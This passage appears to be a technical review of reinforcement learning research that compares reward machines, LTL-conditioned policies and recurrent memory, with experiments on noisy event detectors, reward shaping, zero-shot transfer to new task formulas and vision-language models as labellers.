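Parac and colleagues made a similar comparison with unreliable sensors. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns a reward machine from event reports that may be wrong. For each episode, it draws ten plausible versions of what happened, then looks for a short set of rules that fits most of them. It still requires one reliable signal of whether the episode has ended and, if so, whether it succeeded or failed. The policy receives a probability for each machine state instead of a single state, an approach taken from Li and colleagues' work on noisy events.

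The experiments use three sensor settings, 100, 90 and 80 percent, which give the probability that an event really happened when the sensor reports it. This standard is demanding for rare events. For example, if a sensor on an office grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines is right 99 percent of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none, only 65 percent of its coffee reports are correct, because nearly all the cells it checks have no coffee. To reach 80 percent, it can be wrong on only about one step in 200. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task is unreliable, except when the agent may collect coffee and mail in either order, in which case both of those sensors are unreliable.

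The office tasks use randomly generated maps. In the other environment, WaterWorld, the agent is a ball that steers among twelve moving balls of six colours. The recurrent agent uses PPO with an LSTM and receives the same sensor reports.

| Task | What the agent must do | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Fetch coffee, then reach the office | Solves it at every setting | Never succeeds consistently |
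| CoffeeMail | Fetch coffee and mail in any order, then reach the office | Solves it at every setting | Fails |
| VisitABCD | Visit four places in order | Solves it at 100 and 90 percent, less reliable at 80 | Fails at every setting |
| RGB | Touch a red, a green and a blue ball in order | Solves it at every setting | Learns much more slowly |
| RG-B | Touch red before green, and blue at any point | Solves it at every setting | Learns more slowly but eventually solves it |
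| RGBC | Touch red, green, blue and cyan in order | Solves it at every setting | Makes no progress |

Parac and colleagues also trained an agent with a correct hand-written machine. Prob-IRM usually came close to that agent's final performance but took longer, since it had to learn the machine first. An older method that learns machines without allowing for sensor errors solved the office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with faulty ones.

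The hand-written machine did not always give the best results. When all three sensors in the Coffee task were unreliable, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the correct machine, because that machine had not been designed for bad inputs. At every step there is a small chance of a false coffee report and a false office report, and each one shifts some probability towards "accept". An episode ends once the policy's belief in the final states reaches one half, so over a long episode these shifts can add up and end it before the agent has delivered anything. The probability built up more slowly in the machine that Prob-IRM had learned.

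In another test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the artificial sensors. They averaged 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for decorations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed events and false alarms. Neither the learned nor the hand-written machine led to a fully successful policy, and the learned machine's policy was only slightly worse.

Prob-IRM also has trouble with longer tasks. Parac and colleagues varied the number of places the agent had to visit in order, with sensors at 80 percent. Performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each required report is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all three are right 51 percent of the time and all five only 33 percent, before counting false alarms at other steps. The program then gets too few clean examples of success to work out the rules.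 Writing the machine by hand avoids this problem, but the agent still has to act on the same unreliable reports.

Learning the reward machine also takes computation. In the Coffee task, it took less than 0.01 percent of the training time. In VisitABCD at 80 percent, it took 27 percent on average and 75 percent in the worst run. The computation required tended to rise with both noise and task complexity, so automaton learners can have scaling problems too.

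### Whether the recurrent agent had a fair chance

Recurrent PPO's failure on Coffee is surprising because it happened even with perfect sensors. The agent has to remember only one bit, and other experiments show that recurrent networks can do that. In their study of frozen networks, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train agents to report a bit seen at the start of an episode. Agents with a trained GRU were right every time after a delay of 128 steps, as were agents with a trained linear recurrent network after 512 steps. An LSTM with 32 units can easily store one bit, so the agent in the Coffee task probably failed to learn what to store and how to use it.

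The choice of settings may have contributed. Parac and colleagues tried LSTMs with 8, 16 and 32 units and chose the largest, which suggests a larger one might have done better. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with hidden layers of 32, 64 and 256 units on a simulated walking task in which the agent saw velocities but not positions. Performance improved with each increase in size, though the second increase helped less.

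Parac and colleagues also chose their settings by random search on Coffee and kept them for all six tasks. They list the same PPO settings for every method, including the learning rate, so a value that suited the automaton agents may have held back the LSTM agent. But the LSTM agent did better on two of the WaterWorld tasks than on Coffee, so reusing Coffee's settings on other tasks cannot fully explain its failures.

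The agents with automata also received shaped rewards, which are small payments for progress. The payment for moving from machine state u to u′ is

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ(u) is the number of machine states minus the number of transitions still needed to reach "accept". In the four-state coffee machine, Φ is 2 before the agent has coffee and 3 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, fetching the coffee pays 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. The recurrent agent gets no such payment. Payments of this form do not change which policies are optimal, but they can make those policies much easier to find.

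Parac and colleagues trained Prob-IRM on Coffee with and without reward shaping. Both versions reached similar final performance, although the one with shaping learned faster and did slightly better. Their example of a hand-written reward machine for Coffee has a direct transition from the starting state to "accept", in case coffee and the office are in the same cell. Both non-terminal states are therefore one transition away from success, so Φ is equal in both and the agent gets no bonus for fetching coffee. If the hand-written baseline used this machine, it too solved Coffee without a bonus for the first half of the task.

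Shaping therefore doesn't explain much of the gap on Coffee, but it could matter far more on longer tasks. Suppose an untrained agent completes each stage of a task with probability 0.1 per episode. It will finish a two-stage task about once in 100 episodes and a four-stage task about once in 10,000. With shaping, it gets useful feedback after the first stage, about once in ten episodes, however many stages follow. Recurrent PPO learned RGB, which has three stages, but made no progress on RGBC, which has four. This fits the explanation, but testing it would require training the LSTM with the same shaped rewards. Parac and colleagues tested the automaton with and without shaping, but the LSTM only without it.

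### The invisible path

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) changed the reward but not the memory in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. In their main task, MysteryPath, an invisible path leads across a grid from a fixed starting cell to a visible goal. If the agent steps off the path, it returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout the episode, which lasts at most 128 steps. A good agent remembers which steps were safe, repeats them and then tries a new one.

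The ordinary reward on this task is 1 for reaching the goal. A one-state reward machine reproduces it exactly but stores nothing about the path. To be useful as memory, a reward machine would need a different state for every set of safe and unsafe steps the agent might have discovered. That is far too many states to write by hand, so learned memory has no practical hand-written alternative here.

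The researchers compared agents with five kinds of learned memory and an agent with no memory, using ten training runs of 20 million steps for each. One of the five kinds was RetNet, a linear recurrent network in which older inputs fade at fixed rates. The table gives the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Memory | Reward for the goal only | Also 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | Also small payments for revisiting known cells | Goal reward plus a novelty bonus |
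|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Rewarding progress along the path raised RetNet's success from 0.16 to 0.75 without any automaton in the policy. Rewarding agents for revisiting known cells made every agent worse, so frequent rewards alone were not enough. The reward has to depend on the information the agent needs to remember.

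But the memory mattered too. Under the same improved reward, the LSTM reached only 0.26, and the agent without memory did not improve. The novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for observations unlike those earlier in the episode, also helped RetNet and Gated DeltaNet far more than it helped the LSTM.

The LSTM can work well as a memory in other tasks. In one from the same study, the agent has to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, and the LSTM succeeded 91 percent of the time while RetNet never did. In another, the agent has to see an object near the start of a corridor and choose the matching one at a junction. The LSTM scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, until a novelty bonus raised its score to 98 percent. Like Coffee, this task requires one bit of memory, and the LSTM could evidently hold that bit once the agent was rewarded for exploring.

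A variant of MysteryPath suggests another possible cause of failure on Coffee. When each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128, every agent without a novelty bonus ended with a success rate of zero. The agents learned to stay on cells they knew to be safe, and in the runs for which Malegaonkar and colleagues report the timing, the agents never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Parac and colleagues give a reward of −1 for failure, which in Coffee means stepping on a decoration. Their recurrent agent may have learned to avoid decorations before it learned that deliveries are rewarded.

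These studies suggest that much of the automaton's advantage, and perhaps most of it on some tasks, comes from the training signal. Human knowledge would still be needed, because the progress reward in MysteryPath relies on a simulator that knows where the path is. A designer could likewise use an automaton to compute rewards during training, then deploy a recurrent policy that never sees the automaton's state. However, Prob-IRM solved Coffee without reward shaping, so giving the policy an explicit state also seems to make learning easier on that task.

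### The wider record of learned memory

Weak recurrent baselines are an old problem. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, a 2022 paper by Tianwei Ni, Benjamin Eysenbach and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, argued that ordinary recurrent agents do well on many tasks with hidden information if researchers implement them carefully. Tao and colleagues cite that work as evidence that implementation details can affect scores more than an algorithm's ability to cope with hidden information. In their own experiments on simulated control tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state often beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. The recurrent agents did not have more information, so something else about the networks or their training must have helped.

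Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separated these effects by building two versions of each of ten games, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it. They tested seven kinds of memory, and on average each one made agents perform worse in the fully visible games, where agents need no memory. On BattleShip and MineSweeper, they also varied the size of the memory. A larger recurrent state tended to reduce the loss from hidden information, but adding layers beyond a certain point made training harder. A bigger LSTM might therefore have helped in the Prob-IRM comparison, but only if its settings were adjusted for the larger size.

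In the same experiments, the agents' estimates of future reward depended on old observations even when the current screen contained everything relevant, so one noisy frame could change an agent's choices long afterwards. Automata mostly avoid this weakness. An automaton's state changes only when the labelling function reports an event that matters in the current state, so irrelevant details have no effect unless they cause a false report.

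Frozen recurrent networks depend on the trained layers around them. On 18 tasks from the POPGym benchmark, a frozen linear recurrent network scored 0.464 when Wang and colleagues trained the layers that mix its outputs, and 0.392 when they froze those layers too.

Learned memory can also last well beyond the length of its training episodes. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that keeps at most its latest 32 steps in full and compresses everything older into a fixed-size summary. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door, and has to remember where they are. Like the coffee task, this one has two stages. After training on tasks of 500 steps, the agents maintained their performance for 4,000. Each agent's memory takes up about 250 kilobytes, while a transformer that stored its full history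 would need about 5 gigabytes after a day of making ten decisions per second. Replacing one task's summary with another's shifted the agent's behaviour towards the other task, which shows that the policy was using the summary. The comparison did not include a reward machine.

### An experiment that would test the scaling argument

None of these studies tests the scaling argument's prediction, because none measures how the gap changes as compute grows. Parac and colleagues used a single LSTM size in their main experiments. Tao and colleagues varied the size of the network, as did the POPGym Arcade study, but neither included agents with automata for comparison. Malegaonkar and colleagues kept the training budget fixed for each task.

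A suitable experiment could have agents visit two to twenty places in order. It would compare hand-written reward machines, learned reward machines and several kinds of recurrent memory, giving every agent the same event reports. Each agent would train with and without shaped rewards. The recurrent networks could range from 32 units to several thousand, and the training runs from ten million steps to ten billion, with separate tuning at each size. The total compute should include the search for a learned machine and, if the events come from images, training the detector. Each result would apply to one kind of task, unlike results for multi-task agents that follow new LTL instructions.

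The most informative measurement would be how much compute each agent needs to reach, say, 95 percent success as the number of places grows. If the recurrent agent always needs about ten times as much as the automaton agent, cheaper compute will eventually make the difference unimportant. But if it needs ten times as much for each additional place, a thousandfold increase in compute extends its range by only three places. The chance calculation for unshaped rewards predicts the second pattern, at least for an agent that explores at random. Shaped rewards or a good novelty bonus might produce the first instead. If so, the automaton would have been useful mainly for training, and designers could leave it out of the policy's memory with little loss in performance.

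## Experiments on transfer to new task specifications

In the comparisons so far, each agent was trained on one task and had to be retrained for a new one. The transfer claim is that a policy trained once can carry out formulas that were not used in training. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) tested an early version of this claim on sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks, too many to train on individually.

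With one fixed automaton, a designer can train a separate policy for each state. A new formula produces an automaton with new states, so a general policy needs an input that describes each state in terms that appeared in training.

### From a formula to an action

Suppose an office robot has to fetch coffee and mail in either order, then reach the office, and never break a decoration:

(F(coffee ∧ F(mail ∧ F office)) ∨ F(mail ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office))) ∧ G ¬decoration

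StructLTL, the method in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, would handle this formula as follows, if at most one of the four events happens at each step:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton. Its states record whether the robot has nothing, only coffee, only mail or both, whether it has finished, and whether it has broken something.
2. A search lists the paths from the current state to an accepting state that the run can keep visiting. Here there are two, coffee first and mail first.
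3. Each step of a path becomes a pair of Boolean formulas, one for what to bring about and one for what to avoid. The coffee-first path starts with "coffee, avoiding mail and decorations", because picking up mail would put the automaton on the other path. Then come "mail, avoiding decorations" and "office, avoiding decorations".
4. A value function, learned in training, estimates how likely the policy is to complete each path from where the robot stands. The software picks the best path, and a network turns its formulas into a vector, an embedding, which the policy reads along with its observation.
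5. Whenever the automaton changes state, even by accident, the software repeats the search from the new state.

The policy trains on random sequences of these pairs, starting with short ones, and never receives a whole LTL formula during training. It earns a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for triggering an event it should avoid. The translation software interprets "until" and "eventually".

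### Short-sighted policies and broken rules

LTL2Action tracked the task exactly by formula progression instead of using an explicit automaton. After each event, a graph neural network took the remaining formula as input. But the network had to learn the meaning of the temporal operators from reward. This reward came only when the formula had become *true*, so the method could not handle tasks that never end.

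GCRL-LTL (2023) could handle endless tasks. It searched the automaton for a good sequence of events and trained a policy to reach one event at a time. However, the policy ignored later events, like the office agent that always chose the nearer of two coffee machines. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) fixed this in *DeepLTL* by giving the policy the whole sequence of events to reach and avoid. They compared the two methods in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives among randomly placed coloured zones. On six complex formulas, DeepLTL succeeded 90 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 89 percent for GCRL-LTL, and needed 23 to 42 percent fewer steps.

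Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) went back to single subgoals in *One Subgoal at a Time* because DeepLTL did worse on sequences longer than those in its training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, treats the events to avoid as a hard constraint. It learns a second value function that predicts the worst violation ahead, and uses it to limit what the policy may do in pursuit of its goal. GenZ-LTL also replaces the robot's separate distance readings for blue, green and yellow with one reading for whatever it should reach and one for whatever it should avoid. If a subgoal takes too long, the agent switches to another.

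Guo and colleagues compared the methods in ZoneEnv and in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with letters in random cells. The table gives averages over the four harder formulas in each environment. In the remaining episodes, the agent neither finished the task nor broke a rule.

| Method | LetterWorld: success | LetterWorld: violation | ZoneEnv: success | ZoneEnv: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 24% | 20% | 12% | 17% |
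| GCRL-LTL | 65% | 11% | 70% | 9% |
| DeepLTL | 76% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| RAD-embeddings (pretrained encodings of automata) | 82% | 7% | 70% | 0% |
| GenZ-LTL | 95% | 0% | 98% | 1% |

Safety differed more on endless tasks, which Guo and colleagues ran for ten times the training length. On two ZoneEnv tasks, DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 39 and 38 percent of runs, and GenZ-LTL in 7 and 3 percent. Both methods tracked the formula exactly, so stating a rule exactly does little for safety if the policy treats a violation as just another penalty.

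An agent that is given only its current subgoal still cannot plan for the next one. Abate and colleagues built a small test in which the robot must fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. One-way conveyor belts lead to two rooms. Both rooms contain a parcel, but one has the only hammer and the other has the only wrench. A policy that knows only "get the parcel" cannot tell which belt to take, so it succeeds at most half the time.

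SemLTL addresses another weakness of DeepLTL, which builds the entire automaton and lists every path through it. On one family of LetterWorld tasks, whose automata averaged 1,072 states, DeepLTL had not chosen its first action after ten minutes. SemLTL built about seven states per episode and succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for LTL2Action.

SemLTL describes a state by how much each event would help. For the formula F red ∧ F G yellow, it treats the two parts as unknowns that may each be true or false. One of the four combinations satisfies the formula, so the score is 0.25. After "red", only F G yellow remains, with a score of 0.5. In the current state, "red" would therefore raise the score by 0.25, and "yellow" would not change it. Other numbers in the description show which events will matter after each possible next event. Without them, SemLTL also fell to 50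 percent on the conveyor belts.

### Events that happen together

DeepLTL describes a transition by listing every combination of events that triggers it. With four events a, b, c and d, for example, the list {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} is equivalent to the formula a ∧ ¬c. StructLTL uses the shorter formula, so a policy that has learned to achieve a and b separately is more likely to achieve both at once.

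A 2025 workshop version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* tested this idea on a chessboard. The agent is a white king, and the event "queen" is true on any square that the black queen occupies or attacks. One task is F(queen ∧ (¬knight U rook)). A graph network that read Boolean formulas succeeded on 74 to 99 percent of episodes across seven groups of tasks that end. A transformer that read the sets of combinations succeeded on 42 to 81 percent and did worse than the graph network on all seven groups. DeepLTL, which reads the same sets of combinations with a simpler network, did worse than the graph network on six.

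The transformer's worse results are weak evidence about scaling, because every method trained for the same 15 million steps and the transformer may have needed more. Results also varied widely between training runs. On one set of endless tasks, the graph network averaged 86 percent, while DeepLTL averaged 40 percent with a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs, as it would with two perfect runs and three complete failures.

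### The methods on common ground

Results for the same method vary between papers. Jackermeier and Abate reported success rates of at least 97 percent for DeepLTL on all five of their complex LetterWorld formulas, but Guo and colleagues measured 81 to 91 percent on four formulas from the same paper. This may be because Guo and colleagues always executed the policy's most probable action instead of sampling one. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, September 2026) reimplemented six methods in one code base and trained each ten times. The table gives each method's average success rate on tasks that end.

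| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm among zones | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| GenZ-LTL, merged sensors | 99% | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, all sensors | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |

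GenZ-LTL is almost perfect where a designer can merge the sensors by hand. Without merging, its success with the robot arm drops from 100 to 45 percent, so much of its advantage with the arm comes from a person's knowledge of which readings matter. StructLTL does well everywhere without this knowledge, which is the kind that general methods should replace if the scaling argument is right.

On a simplified version of the conveyor belts, the success rates of GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL fell to 50 percent as soon as the choice of belt depended on a later subgoal. The methods that take the whole task as input generally kept high success rates, even when the decisive subgoal was the 32nd. A variant of ZoneEnv was harder. In it, entering a purple zone removes all the green ones, and the agent has to learn this from experience because no formula mentions it. StructLTL reached 93 percent, DeepLTL 84 and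 GenZ-LTL 70. SemLTL reached only 68 although its policy receives information about the whole task, so a policy can evidently have the relevant information without learning to use it.

Adding events hurt every method except GenZ-LTL with merged sensors. Jackermeier and colleagues trained the robot arm with increasing numbers of event types but always tested it on tasks that used the same eight. StructLTL's success fell sharply beyond nine event types, and GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL without merged sensors had lost most of their success at eleven. A real office has far more than eleven relevant events. Longer training might help, and this can now be tested quickly because the new code trains ten DeepLTL policies in about 8 minutes instead of 14 hours.

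### Plain language and large pretrained models

The agents above all receive formulas, but someone persuaded by the scaling argument would rather give ordinary sentences to a large pretrained model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of instruction in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*. They adapted a model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on images and text, to control simulated robots. Some versions received a sentence, and others received a graph of a temporal logic formula, without an automaton. The graph never changes during an episode, so the policy has to infer from the camera images what it has already done.

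On the CALVIN benchmark, a robot attempts five manipulation tasks in a row. The table gives the average number completed before the first failure, with the share of runs that completed all five in brackets.

| Pretraining | Sentence | Logic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text only | 3.49 (49%) | 2.69 (31%) |
| Also robot data | 3.61 (54%) | 3.58 (55%) |
| Also robot data and practice in reading formulas | – | 3.80 (62%) |

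The middle row is the fairest comparison, and it shows a tie. The logic graph does better only after special preparation, and there is no sentence version with extra training in reading instructions to compare it with. Other robot designs that Liu and colleagues cite complete 4.28 to 4.53 tasks on average, so the design of the vision and action parts can matter more than whether the instruction is a logic graph or a sentence. CALVIN also gives the policy one task at a time, so it doesn't test whether a policy can follow a long formula.

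Logic outperformed sentences more clearly when the policy received the whole task at once. In one task, the robot had to swap two bowls using an empty plate. The policy given a specially prepared logic graph succeeded in 60 percent of 20 trials, and the policy given a sentence succeeded in 5 percent. The graph spelled out the order of the moves, which the sentences could leave implicit, so a longer sentence might have closed part of the gap.

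In the test closest to the transfer claim, Liu and colleagues gave each policy 128 new formulas for a robot arm. Each policy proposed 256 motions per task, and a task counted as solved if any of them satisfied the formula. The specially prepared logic policy solved 60 percent of the tasks, the logic policy without that preparation 48 percent, and the sentence policy 37 percent. All three solved all the tasks with one goal, so the difference came entirely from tasks with several goals or a required order. With only the first proposal counted, they solved 19, 15 and 4 percent, which is too low for a robot that gets one attempt. Liu and colleagues trained each policy only once and only in simulation.

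A formula can also go into a network as a plain string of symbols. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that strings capture complicated tasks less well than graphs do. Their method reads the formula as a graph and builds no automaton, and they report success rates 15 to 45 percent higher on unseen manipulation tasks. The method still tracks the task exactly, because it rewrites the formula after every event, as LTL2Action does. The results therefore suggest that an agent can do without an explicit automaton, but they leave open whether it needs exact tracking.

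### New combinations and new events

The policies transfer well to new combinations of familiar events. StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps, and its success rate stayed high on much longer ones in tests of up to twelve steps. In the warehouse, where a robot moves crates and vases between regions, it trained on conditions that joined at most two events, such as carrying a crate while in region B. On six tasks with conditions that joined three events, it succeeded 77 to 97 percent of the time, while DeepLTL succeeded 4 to 78 percent of the time.

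All six methods in the Jaxolotl comparison assume that the designer knows the possible events in advance and has an accurate labelling function, which in these experiments reads the simulator's internal state. Changing "coffee" to "mail" in a formula works if the agent has practised fetching mail, but changing it to "tea", an event it has never seen, requires a tea detector and, for most of these methods, more training. Merged sensors could in principle remove the need for training, because the policy only learns to approach whatever the "reach" sensor shows, but that sensor would still need input from a tea detector.

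Planning with a language model doesn't remove this limit. *STeP* (2026) combines temporal logic with a vision-language model, but it ties its specifications to conditions and skills that the robot can already handle reliably, which keeps it from generalizing to entirely new tasks. A large pretrained language model has seen the word "tea" in its training data, but none of these experiments tests whether that is enough for an agent to fetch tea. The workshop version of StructLTL proposes using such models to detect events. New events would then need less engineering, though the model could misinterpret the scene.

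## When the automaton is told the wrong events

The agents in the transfer experiments mostly got their events from a simulator, which reports its own state without errors. A real coffee robot would use a camera and a detector, which would sometimes report coffee where there is none. The automaton would then move to "has coffee" and, like a network that makes the same mistake, never recover. When the robot entered the office without coffee, the automaton would record a success.

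Rare errors add up here just as they do when a network tracks the state. If the detector falsely reports coffee with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of every other step, the chance of at least one false transition in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The harm from a missed event depends on the event. If the detector misses the coffee, the automaton stays in u₀ and the robot can go back for another cup, so the error only delays the task. If it misses a broken decoration, the automaton still gives the full reward at the office. A designer who sets a detector's threshold therefore has to know which errors the automaton can recover from.

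Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured the effect of wrong labels on a small grid where the agent had to visit six coloured shapes in a set order of colours. They flipped each label independently with a fixed probability and updated the automaton as if every label were correct. Flip rates of 0.5, 2 and 5 percent put the automaton in a wrong state in 15, 46 and 75 percent of episodes, respectively.

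The designer can make some errors reversible. If the camera shows whether the robot is holding a cup, the designer can add an arrow from u₁ back to u₀ for when the gripper is empty. This only works for facts the robot can check again.

### Tracking a machine state the agent cannot see

Li and colleagues set out the general problem in 2024. In their framework, the agent never sees the true events but uses an "abstraction model" to estimate something useful from the history so far, such as the probability of each event. Correct rewards are available during training but not afterwards.

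They prove that this is equivalent to a partially observable problem whose hidden state is the product pair (s, u). The choice of detector therefore does not change which behaviour is best, because the agent could compute the detector's output from its own history. A good detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn. Hiding the true events does not reduce the best achievable reward if the agent sees the whole environment state, but can reduce it greatly otherwise.

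The agent therefore needs a belief about the machine state. Li and colleagues compare three ways to get one:

- The Naive method takes the detector's best guess as true and updates the machine as usual.
- Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability for every machine state. The new probability of u is the sum of ũₜ₋₁[u′] · M(hₜ)[σ] over all pairs of old state u′ and event set σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u. Here ũₜ₋₁ is the previous belief, and M(hₜ)[σ] is the probability that the detector gives to σ.
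- Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) predicts the machine state directly from the whole history.

### The gold-mining example

A mining robot earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. It cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, but it has a fixed estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. Two cells contain pyrite, and the robot's estimates for them are 0.6 and 0.3.

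The Naive method treats a probability of 0.6 as certainty, so the robot digs at that cell, which is close by, and heads for the depot with a worthless rock.

IBU fails in a less obvious way. After one dig at the other cell, it assigns probability 0.3 to the robot having gold. This rises to 0.51 after a second dig and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, which is 0.97 for ten. The probability should stay at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, and digging there again provides no new evidence. IBU treats each dig as an independent chance of finding gold. In the experiments, the IBU robot dug repeatedly in the same place. The TDM robot, whose belief changed only on the first dig at each cell, tried several cells before going to the depot.

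IBU also cannot revise an earlier belief in light of later evidence. Suppose an event moves the machine to a state it cannot leave, and the event holds either at every step or never, with even odds. If the agent later learns that the event never held, the probability of that state should be 0, but IBU has already assigned it a probability of one half and cannot lower it.

### Red lights and dirty kitchens

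Li and colleagues also trained neural network policies in two small simulated worlds. In one, a car fetches a package and returns home along a road with a traffic light. Its only camera faces forwards, so the car cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection. In the other, a robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can only check from inside the kitchen.

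| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs at a pyrite cell and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same place | Digs at several cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Goes in and does the chores |

The light is red less than half the time, so the Naive car always concludes that it has not run a red light. The training rewards were correct, and the car was penalized for its violations, but only when it got home. By then, its own record contained no violation that could explain the penalty.

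In the kitchen task, IBU treats every step in the foyer as a new 1/3 chance that a chore is done, so after t steps it gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of being done. After ten steps that is 98 percent for each chore and about 95 percent for all three, but the true probability that all three are done is 1 in 27. The Naive robot succeeds here by luck, because it rounds 1/3 down to "not done" and so goes into the kitchen.

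In a third environment, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a specified colour, all three methods learned good policies. Li and colleagues think the car could compensate for an uncertain detector by driving closer to the pillar. If so, agents can act to reduce label errors when the task lets them look again.

### A recurrent network taught by an automaton

Recurrent PPO, which received no estimate of the machine state, made little progress in any of the three neural network experiments. TDM learned about as fast as an agent given the true events and performed about as well in the end.

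TDM's predictor is itself a recurrent network, so the experiment compares learned memory trained with the automaton's help to learned memory trained without it, rather than automata to learned memory. Li and colleagues trained the predictor on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine state at every step. In the settings they list, the recurrent networks pass their error signals back through only four steps at a time. That is a serious handicap for a policy that has to connect a reward with something much earlier, but it matters much less for a predictor that is given the right answer at every step of training.

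In TDM, a person writes the automaton and a program runs it on true events to produce training labels, but the deployed agent never runs it. The agent's learned memory is less exact than the automaton, but it can revise earlier conclusions. The network is not guaranteed to follow the transition table, and it may drift in episodes longer than those it trained on. An inspector can read the table the network learned from, but can't tell from it whether the network follows it.

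TDM also does not transfer easily to a new automaton. Even if the events stay the same, the network would need retraining, although a program could relabel the recorded episodes. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the network to learn, which is a particular worry for safety rules because violations should be rare.

### Learning detectors from reward

Later work has tried to train detectors without labels for every event. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) start from a known automaton and train the detector so that the automaton's predicted rewards match the real ones. This can produce a wrong set of detectors that still fits all the rewards, which they call a reasoning shortcut. For example, in a task to visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order, a detector that labels the lava "door" and the door "lava"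 predicts every reward correctly. The mistake becomes a problem if someone reuses that detector for a task that requires avoiding lava.

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti et al., 2026) extends the method to agents that follow many LTL formulas, and trains the detector and the policy on the same experience. In image-based environments, these agents did about as well as agents given the true labels. Training on many formulas may help rule out shortcuts, since a swap that fits one formula may contradict another.

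Another approach removes the separate detector by letting the automaton's transitions test the raw state directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) does this with conditions on numerical variables. The approach suits coordinates much better than camera images. Prob-IRM (Parac and colleagues) keeps the unreliable detectors and learns the automaton despite their errors.

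### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" without training on the task. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used this way, was nearly as good as a detector trained for the task in the traffic light world. Parac and Ardon measured the accuracy of such labels more closely with Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. It was right 99.6 percent of the time on the coloured grid but averaged only 85.7 percent on images of a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube, with large differences between propositions.

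| Proposition | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is inside the drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |

Locks were easy because a locked handle turns red. For the window, the model did worse than a detector that always answers "no".

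Parac and Ardon partly corrected such errors by adding more written knowledge. Their belief update uses each detector's measured error rates and a description of which events can occur together. For example, every object on the grid has both a colour and a shape. Suppose the detectors catch 90 percent of true events and raise false alarms 5 percent of the time. If they report "red" but no shape, the belief that the agent has reached a red object stays at 6 percent. If they report "red" and "circle", it rises to 84 percent.

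When the robot had to open both the drawer and the window, it succeeded 98 percent of the time with this update, the same as with true events, compared with 59 percent with the Naive method and 49 percent with IBU. The update also had extra automaton states, such as "unlocked", which the other two methods lacked. When the robot had to close and lock both, it succeeded 53 percent of the time with this update and 97 percent with true events. A different learning algorithm reached 92 percent from the same labels, so a policy can sometimes learn well from a poor detector.

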